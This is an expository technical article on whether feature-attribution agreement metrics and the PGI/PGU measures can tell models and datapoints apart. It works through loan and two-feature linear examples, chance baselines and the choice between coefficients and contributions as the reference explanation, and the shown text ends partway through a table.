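# Whether feature-attribution evaluation metrics can distinguish between models and between datapoints

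## Attributions, reference explanations and the metrics that compare them

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number. The number is positive if the input pushed the output up, negative if it pushed the output down, and larger in absolute value the more the input mattered. Developers and auditors use attributions for models that humans can't interpret directly, in fields such as medicine, lending and criminal justice. Dozens of methods produce attributions, and two methods applied to the same prediction often identify different inputs as important.

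An attribution is specific to one model and one input. The most direct metrics for scoring attributions compare them with a reference explanation, which is an attribution that the evaluator takes to be correct. The coefficients of a linear or logistic model seem to provide such a reference, since they describe the whole model. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that scores based on a reference explanation fail to respond properly when the model or the input changes.

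### One loan decision and seven explainers

Suppose a lender trains a logistic regression to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The model takes four features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: income, existing debt, years in the current job, and savings. It first computes a score

$$s(x) = b + 0.8\,x_{\text{income}} - 0.5\,x_{\text{debt}} + 0.3\,x_{\text{job}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{savings}}$$

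and then turns the score into a probability of repayment, $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$. The four values of one applicant make up a datapoint, $x$. An attribution for that applicant is a vector of four signed numbers, say (0.6, −0.2, 0.4, −0.05), which puts income first and has savings counting very slightly against the applicant. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write an attribution as $\phi(f, x)$, a notation that keeps both of its arguments in view.

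An explainer is a method that produces attributions. The simplest is the gradient, which gives the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature at the datapoint, i.e. how fast the output would change if that feature increased slightly. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, so an applicant with no debt gets an attribution of zero for debt. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many copies of the datapoint, each with random noise added. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, a comparison input such as all zeros or the average applicant. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the datapoint and, in its standard form, multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its value and its baseline value.

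LIME and SHAP use only the model's outputs. LIME draws random points around the datapoint, records the model's output at each, fits a small linear model to the results and returns its coefficients. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It takes the change in the output when a feature joins a subset of the other features, and averages that change over all subsets. The resulting attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction. A model can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP has to fill in a value. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between drawing that value from a reference distribution and using values that fit the features still present. The two approaches give the same answer in general only if the features are independent. The random explainer assigns importance at random, so a useful metric should rank it last.

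The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME return slopes, while gradient times input and SHAP return amounts, which depend on how much of the feature the applicant has. Two methods can therefore give different attributions without either being wrong, and choosing a reference explanation also means choosing between slopes and amounts.

### Where the agreement metrics come from

The six metrics most often used to compare attributions with a reference come from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which introduced them for a different purpose, to measure how far two explainers disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always run several explainers on one prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement between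 them.

Of the 25 interviewees, 21 counted a different set of top features as a disagreement, and most looked at the top five to ten. A different order among those features counted for 18, and a different sign for 19. One recalled a loan denial where a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in the other. Sixteen cared about the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary outweighs credit score. Twenty-four said that the sizes of attributions are not comparable between explainers, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns Shapley values.

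Krishna and colleagues followed that advice. All six of their metrics use the size of the attributions only to rank the features. This is sensible for comparing LIME with SHAP, since their attributions are in different units. But it also means the metrics can't distinguish a model in which income matters a hundred times as much as debt from one in which income matters only slightly more, as long as the order and signs of the attributions match.

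That study treated neither of the two vectors as the right answer. The metrics' formulas are symmetric, so swapping the explainers doesn't change the score. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) uses the same metrics to score explanations against a ground truth. It presents a software benchmark that runs explainers on ready-made models and datasets, several of them about credit. For the logistic-regression models, Agarwal and colleagues replace the second explainer's vector with the model's coefficients, which they call the ground truth. This vector is the coefficient reference, and each model has a single one that is the same for every datapoint. Neural networks have no such vector, and Agarwal and colleagues report other measures for them.

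### Six metrics, one example

Let $a$ be the attribution, $r$ the reference, $n$ the number of features, and $T_K(v)$ the set of the $K$ features with the largest absolute values in a vector $v$.

- Feature agreement (FA) is the share of the top $K$ features that the two vectors have in common, $|T_K(a) \cap T_K(r)|/K$.
- Rank agreement (RA) counts a shared feature only if it holds the same rank in both vectors, and again divides the count by $K$.
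- Sign agreement (SA) counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement (SRA) counts a shared feature only if rank and sign both match.
- Pairwise rank agreement (PRA) is the share of all feature pairs that stand in the same order in both vectors.
- Rank correlation (RC) is Spearman's coefficient, $1 - 6\sum_i \delta_i^2 / \big(n(n^2-1)\big)$, where $\delta_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks.

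PRA and RC have no $K$. Krishna and colleagues define them over whatever features interest the user, while OpenXAI computes them over all features. The first five metrics range from 0 to 1, and RC ranges from −1 to 1.

Now take the lender's coefficients as the reference and the vector from above as the attribution.

| Feature | Coefficient | Rank | Attribution | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
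| Debt | −0.5 | 2 | −0.2 | 3 |
| Years in job | 0.3 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Savings | 0.1 | 4 | −0.05 | 4 |

With $K = 4$, both top sets contain every feature, so FA is 1 for any attribution. Income and savings keep their ranks while debt and years in job swap, so RA is 1/2. Three of the four signs match, so SA is 3/4. Only income matches in both rank and sign, so SRA is 1/4. Of the six pairs of features, only debt and years in job are in the opposite order, so PRA is 5/6. The rank differences are 0, −1, 1 and 0, so RC is $1 - 6 \cdot 2/(4 \cdot 15) = 0.8$.

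The same attribution therefore scores anywhere from 1/4 to 1, depending on the metric. RA is especially strict because it checks each feature's exact position rather than the relative order of the features. If an attribution moved income from first place to last and kept the other three features in order, every feature's rank would change. RA would fall to 0, although half of the pairs would still be in the right order (PRA 1/2). RC would be −0.2.

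The table ranks features by absolute value. If both columns were sorted by signed value instead, from most positive to most negative, they would give the same order (income, years in job, savings, debt), and RA, PRA and RC would all be exactly 1. Krishna and colleagues state that the top features are determined by magnitude, but their formulas for RA, PRA and RC refer only to a feature's rank "according to" an explanation. Agarwal and colleagues don't state a rule for the ranks either.

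The benchmark's published results suggest that it picks the top $K$ features by magnitude rather than signed value. On HELOC, a dataset of 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, the random explainer gets an FA of 0.149 and an SA of 0.076. On Adult Income, a census dataset, it gets 0.188 and 0.093. SA is about half of FA in both cases, as expected if the signs of the shared features match by chance half the time. If the benchmark had picked top features by signed value, nearly all of them would be positive in both vectors and SA would be close to FA. The random explainer's PRA and RC would be near 1/2 and 0 under either rule, so they don't show how the benchmark ranks features for those two metrics.

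### From single scores to a table of results

A benchmark needs one number per explainer, but a single applicant yields a different FA for each value of $K$. Agarwal and colleagues first average the metric over datapoints (the first 1,000 in each test set), separately for each $K$. They then plot these averages against $K$ and report the area under the curve, which on a normalised scale is roughly the mean over $K$. PRA and RC need only the first step.

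For the lender's applicant the four top-$K$ metrics go as follows.

| $K$ | FA | RA | SA | SRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

In the written description, $K$ runs over all possible values, but the random explainer's scores don't fit that. A random ranking of $n$ features shares, on average, $K/n$ of its top $K$ with the reference. The mean of $K/n$ over all $K$ from 1 to $n$ is $(n+1)/(2n)$, or about 0.52 for HELOC's 23 features, but the published value is 0.149. If $K$ stops at a quarter of the features, rounded up, the expected value is 0.152. The same cap gives 0.192 for Adult Income (published: 0.188) and 0.167 for the Framingham heart-disease data (published: 0.168). The fit is worst for the Pima diabetes data, where the expected value is 0.188 and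 the published value is 0.154, but the standard error there is 0.02. The published tables therefore very probably use only values of $K$ up to a quarter of the features.

A cap like this has some merit because FA loses all information as $K$ approaches $n$, but it also changes results. With four features, a quarter means $K = 1$, and the lender's attribution would score a perfect 1 on all four top-$K$ metrics despite its wrong sign for savings and its two swapped ranks. Anyone comparing scores from two papers should first check the range of $K$ in each.

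Averaging over datapoints also hides how much an explainer's accuracy varies between them. A mean FA of 0.5 can come from an explainer that gets half the features right for every applicant, or from one that gets all of them right for half the applicants and none for the rest. The difference matters a lot to a rejected applicant who wants to know why they were rejected.

The metrics are still used in both roles. Rawal and colleagues ran OpenXAI's versions as baselines for their own work. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, used FA in its original role, to compare explainers with each other. CID, a new explainer, compares altered copies of a datapoint that flip the model's prediction with copies that don't, and ranks features by how differently their values are distributed between the two. On a diabetes dataset with a logistic regression, and with $K = 4$ by magnitude, SHAP and LIME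 had an FA of 0.84 with each other. CID had an FA between 0.46 and 0.57 with each of the three other explainers in the comparison.

The dataset has eight features, so a random ranking shares on average half of its top four with any other ranking, giving an FA of about 0.5. FA therefore can't distinguish an explainer that has found something new from one that has found nothing. Conti and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that CID offers a complementary view of the model, which may be right, and they went on to test CID by masking features and observing the model's output.

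### Metrics without a reference: PGI and PGU

Masking belongs to a different family of metrics, which dispense with the reference and test the attribution against the model itself. OpenXAI includes two of them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average change in the model's output when noise hits the features that the attribution ranks highest. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the average change when noise hits all the others:

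$$\mathrm{PGI}(x, f, a, K) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x')\big|, \quad x' = x \text{ plus noise on the features in } T_K(a)$$

$$\mathrm{PGU}(x, f, a, K) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x'')\big|, \quad x'' = x \text{ plus noise on the features outside } T_K(a)$$

A good attribution should have a high PGI and a low PGU. Agarwal and colleagues draw 100 noisy copies of each datapoint, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and combine the values for different $K$ using the same area under the curve. Gaussian noise doesn't work for discrete features, so the benchmark flips them with a probability that gives the same average size of change. Neither metric uses a reference explanation, so both also work on neural networks.

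As an example, we apply the formulas to the lender's model with $K = 2$, using the score $s$ instead of the probability to keep the arithmetic simple. The attribution's top two features are income and years in job. Independent noise on them moves the score with a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.085$. The average absolute value of a Gaussian variable is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so PGI is about 0.068. An attribution that ranks features in the same order as the coefficients would have income and debt on top and a PGI of 0.075. PGU is 0.041 for the first attribution and 0.025 for the second. Both metrics therefore rate the coefficient order as better, without using a reference explanation.

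The calculation does not use the signs of the attribution, so reversing every sign would leave PGI and PGU unchanged. It also does not depend on the applicant's own values, because the same noise shifts a linear score by the same amount for every applicant. With a neural network, the shift would not generally be the same for every applicant.

### What a metric should respond to

Rawal and colleagues set out conditions that any metric for attributions should meet, two of which concern the ability to tell cases apart. They also propose their own metric, AXE, which scores an attribution by how well its top features can be used to recover the model's prediction from similar datapoints.

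Datapoint dependence, which they call local contextualization, requires that a metric not always favour the same attribution when the datapoint changes. Model dependence, which they call model relativism, is the same requirement for a change of model. Let $q(x, f, a)$ be the score that a metric gives to attribution $a$ for datapoint $x$ and model $f$. The metric violates datapoint dependence if the set of highest-scoring attributions is the same for every $x$, and violates model dependence if it is the same for every $f$. Both requirements are weak. A single pair of datapoints with different sets of highest-scoring attributions is enough to satisfy the first, and a metric that satisfies it may still be very coarse.

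Rawal and colleagues object to fixed references because they make an attribution's score independent of either the datapoint or the model. If an evaluator uses one reference per model, as with coefficients, the same attribution scores best for every applicant. One reference per datapoint has the other problem. Their example is image classifiers, where evaluators often mark the region of a picture that shows the object and reward attributions that highlight it, whether or not the model used that region. They report that all six agreement metrics fail both requirements and that PGI and PGU pass both. For a coefficient reference, the failure on datapoint dependence is hard to dispute, but the failure on model dependence is less obvious, because a new linear model has new coefficients and therefore a new reference.

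It is easy to mix up this question about the metric with a question about the explainer, namely whether its attributions change with the model and the input. Take two applicants who are alike except for their debt:

| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second applicant | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Gradient times input, applied to the score, returns (0.40, −0.45, 0.06, 0.04) for the first applicant and (0.40, 0, 0.06, 0.04) for the second. Debt is the most important feature for the first applicant and the least important for the second, so the explainer's output depends on the datapoint. The metric's output also changes, with an RC against the coefficients of 0.8 for the first applicant and 0.4 for the second. But the metric still fails datapoint dependence, because for both applicants the top score goes to an attribution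 that ranks the features in the same order as the coefficients. The second applicant's score is lower only because her attribution is further from that fixed order.

The plain gradient of the score, by contrast, returns (0.8, −0.5, 0.3, 0.1) for both applicants and gets an RC of 1 each time, although it doesn't depend on the datapoint. The random explainer returns a new vector for every applicant and every model. Variation in the attributions or their scores therefore isn't evidence that a metric can distinguish two cases. Testing the metric requires holding the candidate attributions fixed, changing the applicant or the model, and checking whether the metric's ranking of the attributions changes.

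## What the formulas imply: different models and attributions with the same score

With two features, every possible attribution is a point $(i_1, i_2)$ in a plane, so one plot covers them all and this test doesn't require picking candidates. Rawal and colleagues draw such plots for the linear model $y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2$ with $(\beta_1, \beta_2) = (0.7, 0.3)$. In the coefficient reference, $X_1$ ranks above $X_2$ and both signs are positive.

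### Eight wedges with constant scores

With $K = 2$, both top sets contain both features, so the scores depend only on the signs of the two entries and on which is larger in magnitude. RA is 1 if $|i_1| > |i_2|$ and 0 if $|i_1| < |i_2|$. It can't be 1/2, because two features are either both in the right place or both in the wrong one. SA is half the number of positive entries. SRA equals SA where the order is right and is 0 where the order is wrong. The two axes and the two diagonals divide the plane into eight wedges, and all three scores are constant within each wedge.

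| Signs of $(i_1, i_2)$ | Larger in absolute value | RA | SA | SRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | $i_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +, + | $i_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| +, − | $i_1$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| +, − | $i_2$ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| −, + | $i_1$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −, + | $i_2$ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| −, − | $i_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −, − | $i_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attributions (0.7, 0.3), (0.51, 0.50) and (1000, 0.001) all lie in the wedge $i_1 > i_2 > 0$. All three get a perfect score on all six agreement metrics, although the second describes two almost equally important features and the third describes a model whose output barely depends on $X_2$.

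The same holds for the model, because the formulas treat the attribution and the reference alike. Rawal and colleagues list three other models, with coefficients (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) and (0.02, 0.01). Raising $X_2$ from 0 to 1 adds 0.01 to the first model's output and 0.98 to the second's, while the third barely responds to either feature. But the formulas depend only on the order and signs of the coefficients, and all three models have $\beta_1 > \beta_2 > 0$. Every attribution in the plane therefore gets the same score for these models as for (0.7, 0.3), a result Rawal and colleagues call absurd.

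An example with two features makes the metrics look coarser than they usually are. $d$ features have $d!$ possible orders and $2^d$ patterns of signs, so there are $2^d\,d!$ wedges. That is 8 wedges for two features, 384 for the lender's four and 645,120 for seven. Two unrelated models with seven features will hardly ever fall into the same wedge.

But no single metric uses all of that detail. Seven features form 21 pairs, so PRA can take at most 22 values. If $K$ stops at a quarter of the features, as it very probably does in the published OpenXAI tables, the four top-$K$ metrics use only the two largest of the seven coefficients. The order and signs of the other five don't affect the scores as long as they stay smaller in magnitude than those two.

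### A fixed optimum and poor resolution are different faults

Rawal and colleagues take the plots as evidence that the agreement metrics violate both datapoint dependence and model dependence. But the plots could support two different criticisms. One is that the metric has a fixed optimum, meaning that the best-scoring attribution never changes. The other is that the metric has poor resolution, meaning that it gives the same score to many different attributions or models. The requirements as worded in 2025 concern only the fixed optimum.

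For datapoints, the optimum really is fixed, as it was for the lender's two applicants. The better explanation, given in the main text, is that the reference is constant. The wedges, which the caption of the plots gives as the reason, are irrelevant. Even a metric with perfect resolution would have this fault if it used the same reference, and a coarse metric would not have it if the reference changed order or sign between applicants.

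For models, the optimum moves. The table below starts from (0.7, 0.3), changes the coefficients, and gives whether the set of best-scoring attributions changes.

| New coefficients | What changed | RA, PRA, RC, and FA at $K = 1$ | SA at $K = 2$ | SRA at $K = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.98) | Sizes only | No | No | No |
| (0.3, 0.7) | Order | Yes | No | Yes |
| (0.7, −0.3) | One sign | No | Yes | Yes |
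| (−0.7, −0.3) | Both signs | No | Yes | Yes |

The attribution (0.6, 0.2) has an RA of 1 for the original model and 0 for the model with coefficients (0.3, 0.7), for which (0.2, 0.6) would score best. On this reading, one such pair of models is enough to satisfy model dependence, so the coefficient reference passes. Rawal and colleagues conclude that all six metrics fail, but their examples show only that *some* changes of model leave the optimum unchanged.

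The verdict would be right if the reference belonged to the datapoint, as the marked regions of a picture do. So a cross next to "FA" or "RC" isn't really a property of the formula, because whether the optimum is fixed depends mostly on the reference. The resolution does depend on the formula.

The metrics have poor resolution, and in one respect it is worse than the examples of Rawal and colleagues suggest. In the last row of the table, every coefficient has the opposite sign. If the lender made this change, the applicants with the highest scores would become those with the lowest. But when features are ranked by magnitude, FA, RA, PRA and RC would give every attribution the same score as before. Only the SA and SRA scores would change.

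The metrics can also change sharply when the model barely changes. For features between 0 and 1, the outputs of the models (0.99, 0.98) and (0.98, 0.99) differ by at most 0.01 if their intercepts are equal. Yet the RA of every untied attribution flips from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, because the order of the two coefficients is reversed. Retraining a model on slightly different data could easily cause such a reversal. A change in RA, or the lack of one, therefore doesn't show how much the model changed.

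In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) reword model dependence in a way that fits their example better. A Rashomon set is a set of models that perform about equally well. Under the new wording, a metric must favour different explanations for any two models in the set that make similar predictions by different internal mechanisms. Their new example compares the models (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3) and assumes that they predict similarly on the test data. All six metrics favour the same attributions for both models, so they violate model dependence if one such pair counts as a violation. This standard is much stricter than the 2025 one, and AXE has to meet it too.

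It isn't obvious that a metric should meet this requirement. An attribution with $i_1 > i_2 > 0$ means that both features raise the output and that $X_1$ matters more, which is true of both models. That is enough for a data scientist who wants to know whether salary outweighs credit score, but not for an auditor who needs to know by how much.

### Extreme values of K, ties and zeros

Some scores carry no information about the attribution. With $K = 0$, FA is zero shared features divided by zero, which is undefined, so Rawal and colleagues set it to 0. This is harmless for a single score, but if an average over $K$ included it, even a perfect attribution would score less than 1. The problem can't arise in OpenXAI, where Agarwal and colleagues allow $K$ to be a whole number from 1 to $d$, a code for "all features", or a fraction of $d$ rounded up.

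At the other end, with $K = d$, FA is always 1, as it was for the lender's four features. All attributions tie for first place whichever model the evaluator chooses, so FA has a fixed optimum for models as well as datapoints. Its range also narrows as $K$ approaches $d$. Once $K$ exceeds half of $d$, two top sets must share at least $2K - d$ features. With seven features and $K = 5$, they share at least three, so FA can only be 3/5, 4/5 or 1.

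Rawal and colleagues make two errors about the two-feature case, and the 2026 paper repeats them. They list 0, 0.5 and 1 as the possible values of FA at $K = 1$, but each top set then contains a single feature, so FA can only be 0 or 1. The value 0.5 also conflicts with their correct remark that FA at $K = 1$ equals RA at $K = 2$, which can't be 0.5 either. They also describe RC as undefined for two features, but with $n = 2$ Spearman's formula reduces to $1 - (\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2)$. RC is therefore 1 if the orders match (both differences are 0) and −1 if they don't (the differences are 1 and −1). Neither error affects the argument about the wedges.

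RC is undefined if the two features tie, $|i_1| = |i_2|$. The usual convention gives both the average rank of 1.5, so the ranks don't vary and the correlation is 0 divided by 0. (The shortcut formula would give 0.5, but it is valid only without ties.) Ties are common wherever attributions or coefficients are exactly zero. Some training methods set the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero, and gradient times input returns zero for any feature whose value is zero.

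PRA handles ties badly. Krishna and colleagues define an indicator for each pair of features that is 1 if the feature listed earlier in the data is more important and 0 otherwise, and PRA counts the pairs for which both vectors have the same indicator. PRA therefore treats a tie as if the later feature were more important. For example, an attribution of all zeros contains no information about the model, but its PRA is 0 against the reference (0.7, 0.3) and 1, a perfect score, against (0.3, 0.7). With any number of features, an all-zero attribution gets a perfect score if the columns are ordered from least to most important in the reference, so reordering the columns can change the score.

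Ties may also have affected published scores. German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, has 20 features, which OpenXAI expands to 60 columns by splitting categories into yes/no columns. Each feature can supply at most one nonzero column per applicant, so at least 40 columns are zero. Gradient times input gives every zero column an attribution of zero, so at least 780 of the 1,770 pairs of columns are tied. Its published PRA on this dataset is 0.465, meaning that slightly fewer than half the pairs are in the right order, but its RC is positive, at 0.122. Rankings without ties can also produce this combination, so ties may not be the cause, but they are the first explanation to check.

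Zeros cause a separate problem for SA and SRA. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which uses the same six metrics, gives a feature's importance one of three signs: positive, negative or zero. Under this rule, an attribution of 0.0001 for a feature with a coefficient of zero counts as having the wrong sign, just as a large error in the wrong direction would. Explainers that rely on random sampling, such as LIME, will rarely return an exact zero. If the software uses only two signs, it has to treat zero arbitrarily as positive or negative.

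### What a random explainer scores

Suppose the random explainer puts $d$ features in a random order and gives each a positive or negative sign with equal probability, and the reference has no ties or zeros. A short calculation then gives the expected scores.

As noted, the expected FA is $K/d$. Each of the reference's top $K$ features has a $1/d$ chance of landing on its exact rank, so the expected RA is $1/d$ for any $K$. Signs match half the time, which halves these values to $K/(2d)$ for SA and $1/(2d)$ for SRA. Any pair of features has a probability of 1/2 of being in the same order as in the reference, so the expected PRA is 1/2, and the expected RC is 0. Averaging over all eight wedges gives the same values for $d = K = 2$, with RA and SA both 1/2 and SRA 1/4.

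For seven features, the expected FA averaged over all $K$ is 0.57, which would look respectable to anyone who assumed that random attributions score near 0. COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, has seven features, and Agarwal and colleagues report what the random explainer scored on it:

| Metric | Expected at a given $K$ | Mean over $K$ = 1 to 7 | Mean over $K$ = 1 and 2 | Published for COMPAS |
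|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA | $K/d$ | 0.571 | 0.214 | 0.209 |
| RA | $1/d$ | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.137 |
| SA | $K/(2d)$ | 0.286 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| SRA | $1/(2d)$ | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.067 |
| PRA | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.504 |
| RC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.009 |

As with HELOC and Adult Income, the published values fit a cap at a quarter of the features, which here means $K = 2$.

Krishna and colleagues compared explainers on a neural network for COMPAS with $K = 5$ and observed higher values for PRA and FA than for the other four metrics. Random rankings would produce the same pattern. At $K = 5$ their expected FA is 0.71 and their expected PRA is 0.50, against 0.36 for SA, 0.14 for RA, 0.07 for SRA and 0 for RC. An FA of 0.8 here is only 30% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

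Krishna and colleagues also found lower RA and SRA on German Credit than on COMPAS, and suggested that the larger number of features may be the reason. The formulas support this at least partly, since the expected RA for an explainer that ranks features at random falls from 1/7 on COMPAS to 1/20 on German Credit. They also found that RA declines as $K$ grows, which chance can't explain, because the expected RA of random rankings doesn't depend on $K$. The explainers' rankings probably agree more on the top feature than on those further down.

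The score for a single datapoint can be far from the expected value, so a good score for one applicant may be due to chance. With no ties, the RC of a random ranking of $d$ features has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d-1}$, which is about 0.41 for seven features. With two features, a random attribution gets a perfect SRA one time in eight.

### Would a distance based on magnitudes help?

Since the agreement metrics discard the sizes of the attributions, one remedy is to compare the vectors directly. The Euclidean distance $\lVert a - r \rVert$ is the length of the difference between attribution and reference, so a perfect score is 0. Cosine similarity, $a \cdot r / (\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert r \rVert)$, measures how closely the directions of the two vectors match, and its best score is 1. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) uses Euclidean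 distance, along with feature and sign disagreement, to compare explainers with each other rather than with a reference.

Here are the scores of the attribution (0.7, 0.3) for the four models from the two-feature example.

| Model's coefficients | SRA | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| (0.99, 0.98) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
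| (0.02, 0.01) | 1 | 0.998 | 0.74 |

Both measures improve the resolution. With Euclidean distance, the only best attribution for each model is its own coefficient vector. Cosine similarity also gives the best score to any positive multiple of that vector. The models with coefficients (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.98) therefore no longer have the same best attributions under either measure.

The last two distances in the table are exactly equal, although the models are very different. The coefficients differ from the attribution by 0.29 and 0.68 in one case and by 0.68 and 0.29 in the other. Any metric that reduces a vector to one number will produce coincidences like this, so regions or curves of equal score can't by themselves disqualify a metric. The size of those regions matters, and so does whether the best attribution changes with the model.

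A serious drawback of Euclidean distance is that it depends on the units of the attributions, which differ between explainers. Krishna and colleagues avoided magnitudes for this reason. Take the lender's model, with coefficients (0.8, −0.5, 0.3, 0.1), and an applicant with a predicted repayment probability of 1/2. The gradient of the probability is a quarter of the gradient of the score, or (0.2, −0.125, 0.075, 0.025). It has every sign and ratio right, but its distance from the coefficients is 0.75. The earlier attribution (0.6, −0.2, 0.4, −0.05) swaps two ranks and gets one sign wrong, but would count as better because its distance is only 0.40. If the coefficients are small, even an attribution of all zeros scores well. Its distance from the coefficients (0.02, 0.01) is 0.02.

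Cosine similarity avoids this: the gradient of the probability scores 1 and the flawed attribution scores 0.93. But it can't distinguish a model from one with every coefficient doubled. This would matter to a lender who sets interest rates by the predicted probability, but not to one who only uses yes/no decisions, since doubling the intercept and every coefficient leaves all decisions at a threshold of zero unchanged. Cosine similarity also corrects only for a factor common to all features, so it doesn't correct SHAP's attributions, which differ from the coefficients by a different factor for each feature.

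Neither measure removes the fixed optimum for datapoints. The reference is still the same vector for every applicant, so the same attribution still scores best for all of them. Under Euclidean distance, only that one attribution gets the best score, whereas under the agreement metrics a whole wedge of attributions can tie for it. Removing the fixed optimum would require a reference that varies with the applicant, which may not be appropriate for a linear model, since its slopes are the same everywhere.

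## Coefficients or contributions: which reference a linear model supplies

A linear model also has an exact explanation that does vary with the applicant. The coefficients show how much the output would change if a feature rose by one unit. The contributions show how much each feature added to the output for one datapoint, counted from a baseline. A feature with coefficient $\beta_i$, value $x_i$ and baseline value $b_i$ contributes

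$$c_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - b_i).$$

The contributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the datapoint and the baseline. The coefficients and the contributions can both be computed exactly from the model's formula, so both are correct and either could serve as the reference.

### Two correct explanations with opposite rankings

Take the model with coefficients (0.7, 0.3) again, use a baseline of zero, and score its exact contributions against its coefficients.

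| Datapoint | Contributions | FA at $K = 1$ | RA at $K = 2$ | RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 2) | (0.07, 0.60) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (2, 0.1) | (1.40, 0.03) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (0.1, 2), $X_2$ contributes 0.60 of the total 0.67. An explainer that returns each feature's contribution gets the worst possible score on all three metrics at this point, but a perfect score at (2, 0.1).

Such an explainer's average score depends on the data. If both features are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, $X_1$ contributes more than $X_2$ with probability 11/14, so exact contributions have a mean FA of 0.79 at $K = 1$. An evaluator could easily interpret this score as a 21% error rate, although the explainer makes no errors.

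With the contributions as the reference, the agreement metrics satisfy datapoint dependence. At (0.1, 2) the best attributions rank $X_2$ first, and at (2, 0.1) they rank $X_1$ first. But the contributions depend on a baseline, which someone has to choose. If it is (1, 1) instead of zero, the contributions at (0.1, 2) change from (0.07, 0.60) to (−0.63, 0.30), so $X_1$ ranks first again, with a negative contribution. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) shows the effect of the baseline on a neural network trained on simulated data. One feature's effect equals its own value, which is 2 on average. Integrated Gradients gives this feature about 2 on average with a baseline of zero, and about 0 with the average as baseline.

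Coefficients don't need a baseline, but they depend on the units. If the lender recorded savings on a scale from 0 to 0.1 instead of 0 to 1, the coefficient would rise from 0.1 to 1.0. Savings would move from last place to first in the reference, although no prediction would change. The contribution of savings would stay the same, because the coefficient would be ten times larger and the values ten times smaller. Agarwal and colleagues rescale every feature so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1, so the ranking they treat as ground truth depends partly on those two values.

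### What each explainer returns on a logistic model

For a logistic model, the gradient of the predicted probability $p = f(x)$ follows from the chain rule. The slope of $1/(1+e^{-s})$ with respect to the score $s$ is $p(1-p)$, and the slope of the score with respect to feature $i$ is $\beta_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\beta_i.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive and the same for all features, so multiplying the coefficients by it changes neither their order nor their signs. The gradient therefore gets a perfect score on all six agreement metrics at every datapoint, whatever the coefficients are. SmoothGrad replaces $p(1-p)$ with its average over the noisy copies, which is also positive, so its scores are perfect too.

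Along the line from the baseline $b$ to the datapoint, the score changes at a constant rate, so the average gradient in Integrated Gradients has a simple form:

$$\beta_i \cdot \frac{f(x) - f(b)}{s(x) - s(b)}.$$

The fraction is positive because the probability rises with the score. Integrated Gradients also returns a positive multiple of the coefficients before it multiplies by $x_i - b_i$. Its standard form includes that multiplication, so it returns a positive multiple of the contributions instead. A single software setting therefore determines which of the two explanations the method returns.

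With independent features, SHAP's attributions for the score are exactly $\beta_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's average. These are the contributions with the average datapoint as baseline. SHAP's attributions for the probability aren't an exact multiple of the contributions, because the logistic function is nonlinear, but they are usually close to one. The table gives the attributions of the predicted probability for the model with coefficients (0.7, 0.3), an intercept of zero and a baseline of zero.

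| Explainer | At (0.1, 2) | At (2, 0.1) | FA at $K = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.157, 0.067) | (0.109, 0.047) | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, without multiplication | (0.169, 0.072) | (0.150, 0.064) | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | (0.016, 0.134) | (0.218, 0.005) | 0 and 1 |
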